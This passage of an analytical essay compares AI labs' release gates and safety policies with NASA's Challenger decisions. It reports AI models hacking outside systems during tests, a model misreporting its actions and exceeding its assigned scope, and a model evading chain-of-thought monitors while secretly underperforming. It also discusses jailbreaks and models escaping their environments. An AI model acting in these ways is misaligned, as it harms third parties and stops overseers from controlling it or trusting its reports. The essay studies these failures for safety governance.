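OpenAI also limited access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, the default version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate an attack on a software flaw, while the version for approved defenders completed 92 per cent. OpenAI could release one model with different limits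 for different users, whereas NASA could only launch the shuttle or not launch it.

For the second danger, OpenAI based a test on the July incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

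OpenAI also published results that weaken its case. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol, and includes less incriminating information there. In one test, staff told each model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly held back on a test.

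Most of these findings come from tests in which staff told Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure its abilities more than its tendencies. They still matter for any release gate that relies on capability tests, because a model may be able to perform differently when it is being tested. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol did not face this problem with the O-rings, though they misjudged them for years.

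Some outside testing was also unfinished. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, had limited time to study how well people could monitor Astra and could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. At NASA's top review, the unfinished tests would probably have gone on the list of open work to finish before launch. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that the testing was incomplete and released the model.

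The tests that the institute completed, which OpenAI reports in the same system card, suggest that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. One test measured how well the model solves competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. In another test, Astra followed a restriction on what it wrote in its chain of thought in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

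When a model needs less written reasoning, a monitor has less to read. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors did better when they also saw the model's actions, and one built for that setting caught almost all the sabotage.

OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the surrounding systems is also limited, because the model may behave less well in situations that don't resemble its training. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card, which says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

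### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

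Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the Journal did not identify the evaluations.

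The Journal reported that the new model was more deceptive than the earlier one. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be connected with the failure, because a model that gives up less readily has more chances to overstep its limits. OpenAI had identified persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one cause of the July breach. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Jain spoke of a trade-off in safety work, but the link to July is an inference.

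OpenAI's announcement decided only whether the model would be released to users. The company could still retrain the underlying model, keep it for research or let staff use it. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that development had to be safe inside the company too, but that for users "we have an extremely high bar". If the internal bar is lower, a model can fail the release gate and remain in use inside the company, which is where the July harm began. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

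### What made a "no-go" possible

Jain explained what was wrong with the model. We can only infer why those problems were enough to stop it, but the earlier cases suggest some answers.

Unlike Boisjoly in 1986 and the GPT-4o testers in 2025, the safety staff had measurements to support their objection, which rested partly on two evaluations in which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra. Comparing a new model with its predecessor also makes it harder for standards to slip gradually, as NASA's did with the O-rings. But this works only if the earlier model was safe enough to serve as a standard, and GPT-6 Astra's greater ability to evade monitors gives some reason to doubt that it was.

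OpenAI had also promised in 2025, after the sycophantic update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Jain's explanation matches that promise more closely than the capability thresholds, since the complaint was about how the model behaved, not about a new dangerous ability. If OpenAI did apply the 2025 rule, its experience with the sycophantic update contributed more to this refusal than its definition of Critical did.

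OpenAI was also able to wait because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. Two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had joined it on 22 September, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. Refusing GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up an upgrade, but OpenAI still had a flagship model to sell. NASA also had an alternative when it made its Starliner decision in 2024.

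Public attention probably made it easier to refuse the release. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had accessed an Australian health system database, and Altman had publicly supported a slower pace of development. It would have been hard to defend releasing a model that OpenAI's own tests had shown was more likely to exceed its authority. But publicity was also a reason not to refuse, because cancelling a major product on the eve of a developer conference was embarrassing.

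None of this shows that Jain's team could have stopped the release alone. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive makes the final go/no-go decision, so the refusal may have depended on his agreement. At NASA in 2006, O'Connor and Scolese recorded "no-go", and Griffin launched anyway. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision would be stronger evidence of the team's independent authority if Altman had wanted to release the model, but there is no public evidence that he did.

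## Anthropic's release rules and precautionary decisions

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability. Anthropic had made a similar decision about its model Claude Opus 4 fifteen months earlier, and announced it on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It released the model under safeguards called ASL-3, which it had never used for a release before, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind that decision and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

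### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for sets of safeguards, each stricter than the last. Each set had a deployment standard to stop people from misusing the model and a security standard to stop them from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says all the company's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding against opportunistic theft.

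Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Staff compared this help with what the same people could achieve with funding, up to a year and the online resources available in 2023.

To keep a model under ASL-2, staff had to make a case that it was well short of the threshold. They had to:

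- identify the most likely and most serious ways an attacker could use the model;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills;
- test it without its safety training, and with the tools a realistic attacker would have;
- forecast how much further training and better techniques might improve its results.

If Anthropic could not make the case that AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) was sufficient, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards. Anyone with doubts about the model needed only to show that the case for ASL-2 was incomplete. Thiokol's engineers could have met the same standard in 1986 by showing that the case for launching Challenger was incomplete.

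The evidence on Opus 4 was worrying but indirect. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, which stand in for real weapons work. It did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold.

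None of this showed that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4's help. Anthropic's advisers described building one as long, skill-intensive and prone to failure, and proxy tasks test only part of that work. The company was still studying the question when it released the model, and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, although it had not yet specified what ASL-4 would involve.

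Anthropic treated doubt about Opus 4 as a reason for caution, but the precaution was fairly easy to take. After Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to use ASL-3 for its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the safeguards were necessary, partly to get practice with them. Anthropic therefore did not have to choose between releasing the model and waiting, whereas the doubt at Thiokol was a reason to delay the launch. The decision on Opus 4 shows that Anthropic would add safeguards it had already prepared, but not that it would hold back a finished model because of the same doubt.

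OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. As a precaution, it gave a High rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online.

### What the safeguards covered

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screened users' requests and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic wanted above all to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of prompting that reliably get past a model's defences on many questions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered four kinds of weapon. Outside testers and others had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified remedies for them.

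Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks after release, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of each discovery. Its safety argument therefore depended on work it had not yet done. A model's owner can keep repairing its defences after release, whereas a shuttle had to be ready at launch. But these repairs help only if somebody notices the failure before an attacker has made much use of it.

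Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. These included requiring two people to authorise access to the model weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow a theft because the weights are very large files.

On 14 May, eight days before it announced the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the safeguards had to stop. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as any insider who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the abilities covered by ASL-3 did not warrant protection against these people. That may be right, but when a company narrows a requirement just before declaring that it has met it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether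 new analysis or the approaching release prompted the change. The same uncertainty applies to NASA's 1983 waiver for the booster joint.

### The pause commitment before and after version 3.0

Anthropic described the 2025 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

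A footnote weakened all of this. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, the clause applied in 2023 only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

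Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what the company recommends for the whole industry, and most of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It promises to delay a model only under two conditions, both of which depend on competitors.

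| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general duty to stop; assess the risk in a published report |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | The same rules apply | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
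| All rivals at that level have strong safeguards | The same rules apply | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No duty to delay; if comparison with rivals plays a major role in going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve |

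Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, on changes to the policy. For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The two versions treat uncertainty differently. Under the 2025 version, staff who could not tell how dangerous a model was had to assume the worse case. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that all its competitors are being careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. Neither condition applies in the most likely case, a close race with rivals whose precautions outsiders cannot see.

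Anthropic also replaced a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on that judgment alone. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy set a much higher threshold and turned the affirmative case into a recommendation for the industry.

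### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist.

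The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

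All three rested on the argument that if Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

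Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gave a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the old rules distorted risk assessment, because staff knew an unwelcome finding could bring requirements the company could not meet. He expected a unilateral pause in the current climate to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He could imagine circumstances that would justify a pause, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

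Karnofsky's point about distortion is the strongest of these. When applying a rule would have severe consequences, people are tempted to find that it does not apply. NASA's managers had a similar incentive in 2002, when calling the loss of foam an anomaly could have delayed a flight. The prediction about rivals is plausible but harder to test, and it comes from a company that would lose money by pausing.

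### The critics' reply

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, though he had written in the post that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

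The policy's text supports both sides. A footnote made the commitment conditional, but the first sentence of the executive summary stated it without conditions, and few readers would expect a footnote to override that. During the Opus 4 launch, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post, still described the basic promise as not releasing an overly risky model until the company had sufficient safeguards.

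Williams and Freund were more concerned about the consequences. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies may weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that calls the risk too high but justifies a release would attract much less attention. They suggest that Anthropic could have kept more of the commitments that placed little burden on it, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

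Even so, they came to see the change fairly favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also noted that it had not lowered any existing safeguard.

NASA's history gives some support to their argument about honesty. The O-ring constraint that Mulloy repeatedly waived protected nobody. But an unenforced rule still gives an objector something to cite. An employee who thought a model too dangerous could have pointed to the 2025 policy and asked why the company was not pausing. Under version 3.0, the same employee would often have to argue that a pause was wise, which puts more of the burden on the objector.

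### Waiver or revised requirement?

Version 3.0 changed the requirement for all future models, so it was not a waiver, which would have excused only one. Karnofsky also denied that Anthropic was responding to a high risk of catastrophe from its current models. The old footnote was closer to a waiver written in advance, but Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the footnote.

The change is better described as a revised requirement. The board approves such changes, and Anthropic published the new text with its reasons, so it was far more open than Mulloy had been with Moore and Aldrich. In one way, though, a revision weakens protection more than a waiver does, because nobody has to justify the exception again. Somebody has to sign a waiver again for the next flight, which gives people another chance to object.

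Anthropic had also relaxed requirements before. Its first policy called for tests every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, partly because rushing made the tests worse. It also dropped a requirement to keep a sixfold margin of scale between its current models and a dangerous one, because its methods could not measure that margin reliably. It then narrowed its security standard in May 2025.

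Each change to Anthropic's policy had a sensible explanation, and so did most of the steps by which NASA came to accept O-ring erosion. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic announced its changes and was not explaining away damage. It also tightened some requirements, for example by extending its risk reports to models used only inside the company. Still, anyone judging the next revision should compare it with the 2023 policy as well as the version it replaces.

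### Mythos Preview and the breaches of July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, mainly for defensive security work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* required this restriction. In 2025 Anthropic had listed cyber operations as an ability to watch and had said it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models strong in this area. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations.

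Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on deployment plans, as they had in 2025. The restriction therefore depended on the company's judgment, and the policy did not require its leaders to treat the next model with similar abilities the same way.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and afterwards paused some of its work. As in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the harm came from testing rather than from a release.

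Anthropic's written conditions for a mandatory delay concerned highly capable models and the state of the competition, not accidents during tests. But the company had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require a pause.

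The pauses support Karnofsky's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean going ahead regardless. But Anthropic paused only after its models had done harm, much as NASA turned cautious about Starliner only after thrusters had failed in flight. The old commitment mattered most for the harder decision to stop because of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### How Anthropic now argues for a release

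Since February 2026 Anthropic has made its main safety argument in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public, and some that only its staff use. The report describes the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

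This last step is a major change from the 2025 policy, which aimed to keep risk below an acceptable level whatever the benefits. Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, and Griffin did something similar with Discovery in 2006. But Anthropic receives the income from a release, while much of the risk falls on people who have no say in it. Discovery's crew at least knew about the dispute over the launch and agreed to fly.

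Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis, which may appear in the system card. Staff draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and inform the board and the Trust.

Outside review is required only when a report on a highly capable model omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, or when the Trust requests a review. Anthropic added the second condition in April 2026. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see an almost complete version of the report, assess its reasoning and redactions, and can publish their disagreements.

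Reviewers could find a serious flaw in the report's argument too late to affect Anthropic's decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were sound.

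## What a developer should have to prove, and when

A burden of proof is a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. On the night before Challenger's launch, nobody could show that a cold joint would hold or that it would fail, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. Lund testified that he had found himself having to prove the motor was not ready. Anthropic applied the opposite rule to Claude Opus 4 when it added ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that the model needed them.

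Which rule suits a decision depends on how bad a mistake in each direction would be, and simple arithmetic gives a first answer.

### The decision rule

Suppose a developer can release a model now, or wait until more work has removed the danger. Waiting costs D, which includes the developer's lost income and whatever users would have gained in the meantime. Releasing now carries a probability p of serious harm, and that harm would cost H. The expected loss from releasing is p × H, so the developer should release if

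p < D / H

For illustration, say a month's delay costs $200 million and the harm would cost $200 billion. The second figure is near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. The threshold is then 1 in 1,000. In practice nobody knows p exactly, and the experts give a range:

| Range of estimates for p | If objectors must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 | Release | Release |
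| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Release | Delay |
| 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 | Delay | Delay |

The burden of proof matters only in the middle row, where the range extends both above and below the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Neither the objectors nor the developer can show which side of the threshold the risk is on.

Averaging the experts' estimates does not remove the need for a default. Suppose three equally credible experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 270, which gives an expected loss of $740 million, nearly four times the cost of delay. But 90 per cent of that average comes from the most worried expert's estimate. If she cannot fully justify it, somebody still has to decide whether to count it and how much weight it deserves.

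The rule also assumes that waiting removes the whole danger. If waiting only lowers the probability from p to q, the developer should compare D / H with p − q. A delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn or repair something, or if conditions improve. Dalal and his colleagues estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut Challenger's chance of catastrophic failure from at least 13 per cent to about 2 per cent. On those figures, launching in the cold made sense only if waiting would have done more than a ninth as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew.

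The threshold also depends on who calculates it. A company bears most of the loss from delay, but it may expect to bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If it counts all of D but only a tenth of H, its threshold in this example rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. It would then release models that are too dangerous for everyone else, even if it estimated the risk honestly.

### What a clean record can prove

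A developer will usually want to point to its record. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. If each flight has the same probability p of ending in a loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24, which equals 5 per cent when p is 11.7 per cent. So even if the risk of losing a shuttle had been more than one in nine on each flight, NASA would still have had about a one in twenty chance of such a clean record.

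The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 11.7 per cent. This is the highest loss rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on what AI developers can learn from Challenger, points out that the shuttle finished with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

When a long record contains no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To support its management's figure of 1 in 100,000 by flight experience alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. At the 24 flights a year it was aiming for, that would have taken 12,500 years.

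The same arithmetic applies to tests of a model. After a thousand test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Ten million uses is not many for a product like ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. To lower the upper bound to one failure in ten million uses, a developer would need about 30 million test runs without a failure.

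Most failures are minor. A developer might tolerate 30,000 clumsy answers but not 30,000 answers that help someone with a weapon, so it has to state what counts as a failure before it runs the tests. The rarer and worse the failure, the less a thousand clean runs can prove about it.

### Cold weather and models that recognise tests

These calculations hold only if each trial has the same chance of failure, one failure does not make others more likely, and somebody notices the failures. Above all, the trials must resemble the use that the developer wants to approve.

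Challenger's launch did not meet the last condition. Twenty of the 24 earlier flights had launched at 66°F or above. If only the four colder flights count, the upper bound on the loss rate rises from 11.7 to 53 per cent. No shuttle had launched near 31°F, so the flight record gave no bound for that temperature.

A model that recognises tests also breaks the condition that testing must match real use, and this is harder to see. Engineers can learn from a forecast that tomorrow will be colder than any earlier launch, but testers may not know that a model has detected the test and is behaving better than it would with a real user. In that case, a million clean runs prove no more about real use than a thousand, because they all measure behaviour under test.

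According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set specific blocking thresholds. They also call for keeping the automated graders used in training from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

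Another problem is that attackers, unlike the cold weather that exposed Challenger's weak joint, deliberately look for weak points in a model. Once one of them finds a way past its defences, thousands of others can copy it, so many failures may happen at once. Test prompts written by staff may miss a prompt that is in wide use a week after release.

Unlike a rocket motor, a model can help build its own test. According to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation when time was short. The company's system card acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such a test. The post offers no evidence that Opus 4.6 did so, but a reviewer would still want someone to check the altered software independently.

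Tests drawn from real use are a partial remedy. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model designed to work on long tasks and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It reports that models which improved on those tests also behaved more safely in actual use. Such a link between test results and actual behaviour is the best reason to trust a test. But these tests cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

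### Limits that engineers can measure

McDonald had a strong argument in 1986 because he could cite the temperature range he understood NASA had qualified the booster motor for. Mulloy disputed what that range applied to, but both men knew that temperature mattered and how to measure it. They could have settled most of the dispute by testing a complete joint in the cold.

Nobody has an equivalent range for a frontier model. Developers know some conditions that make trouble more likely, such as very long tasks and tasks the model cannot complete. But they have no agreed theory of how models fail, so they cannot list all the conditions that matter and test the limits of each. *Reflections on safety*, written by a former spacecraft tester who turned to AI standards, argues that developers cannot reliably predict a system's risks without an understanding they do not yet have. It recommends investing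 in kinds of model whose safety can be proved, even if that delays products.

NASA did not understand its joint either, but its ignorance was more manageable because the next booster would have the same joint as the last one. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and OpenAI gives this "emergent complexity" as the reason rigorous safety arguments are harder for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

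Perplexity, which indicates how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, might help as a common measure. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested using it to help set industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

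Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, which is an advantage in a limit. But it tracks how capable a model is, and only indirectly how dangerous it is. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how readily they exceed their instructions. A perplexity threshold could therefore determine when developers should produce stronger evidence of safety, but it could not serve as that evidence.

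### Staged release and harms that cannot be undone

Some differences between rockets and models favour a lighter burden of proof. NASA could not launch a shuttle in stages, but a developer can release a model to a small group first. If that group uses it 100,000 times without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.003 per cent, or about 300 failures in ten million uses. The developer learns more from this than it could from a thousand laboratory tests, and a failure during the trial would harm fewer people than one after a full release. It can therefore reasonably start such a trial on weaker evidence than it would need for a full release.

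Releasing a model to a small group first works only if those users resemble the later ones. A trial among selected companies shows little about what criminals will do with the model. The developer must also watch for the right failure. OpenAI was not watching for sycophancy when it tested its sycophantic update on a small share of users.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument from The Atlantic that finding problems through product releases and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

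Robinson's point limits what a staged release can justify. Trial and error works well when the errors are tolerable, as sycophantic answers usually are. But someone who steals a model's weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws the product, and no later correction will bring back people killed in an attack. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among the criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. A small first release offers much less protection against such harm, because a single theft or a single attacker may be enough to cause it.

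### Risk to people who never agreed to it

Astronauts choose work they know is dangerous. The Challenger crew's consent in 1986 was incomplete, since nobody told them that engineers were worried about the cold, but NASA's rules now require those at risk, or their representative, to accept the risk. Most people whom a dangerous model could harm have never been asked to accept that risk. Hugging Face, for example, had not volunteered to take part in an OpenAI test.

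The decision rule doesn't account for this difference, because it counts a given loss equally whoever bears it. There are good reasons to be stricter when the people at risk have no say and may receive little of the benefit. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable to a crew that wants to fly but too high for a company to impose on strangers.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for what may come next. Amodei is right that zero risk is an impossible standard, but he does not say here how small the risk must be, and a company that will profit from the release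 is poorly placed to decide that for the public.

### Gates before training and internal deployment

A booster is dangerous mainly after ignition, so NASA held its last and highest review just before launch. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, not after a release, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A review held only before public release therefore comes too late to prevent some of the harm.

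*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues more broadly for acting early, because even a company that never releases a dangerous model may develop methods that someone else can steal and use. Westover compares a gate at deployment to planning to brake at the edge of a cliff. Stopping AI development may take longer than expected, and other countries will have little time to agree to stop as well.

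An earlier gate is difficult because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Before training, the developer can offer evidence about the previous model and about the environment where the new one will run. It should have to prove that the model could not escape that environment and that someone would notice if it tried. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. These attacks provide useful evidence, but the model in training may become better at breaking out than the models that tested the environment.

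Apollo is a better precedent here than the shuttle. The forum post on Apollo describes how NASA tested the command module in Earth orbit on Apollo 7, took it into lunar orbit on Apollo 8, tested the lunar module near Earth on Apollo 9, and on Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing. Each flight gave NASA evidence for the next. A developer can do the same by examining versions of a model saved at intervals during training, before the model reaches its full ability.

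What a developer should have to prove would then change from stage to stage:

| Before the developer... | It should have to show that... | Evidence it could use |
|---|---|---|
| starts or continues a training run | the model cannot leave its environment, and staff can stop the run in time | Attacks on the environment by earlier models and saved versions; drills with the alarms |
| lets staff use the model widely | the model stays within its instructions on long, realistic work | Tests based on past incidents; monitored trials |
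| gives some customers access | its safeguards hold against determined misuse, and the weights are secure | Attempts by outsiders to break the safeguards; security tests |
| releases it to everyone | the limited release gives grounds for expecting few serious failures | The number of uses, the failures found, and how the early users differ from later ones |

The evidence should be strongest for the steps that are hardest to reverse. For example, a developer should have to satisfy the last row before publishing a model's weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterward.

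### How a safety case works

Such a structured body of proof is usually called a safety case. A full one could run to hundreds of pages, and Anthropic would ideally want it to conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case argues only that a system is safe enough, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes to mean that it does not pose unacceptable risk. Somebody must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the argument.

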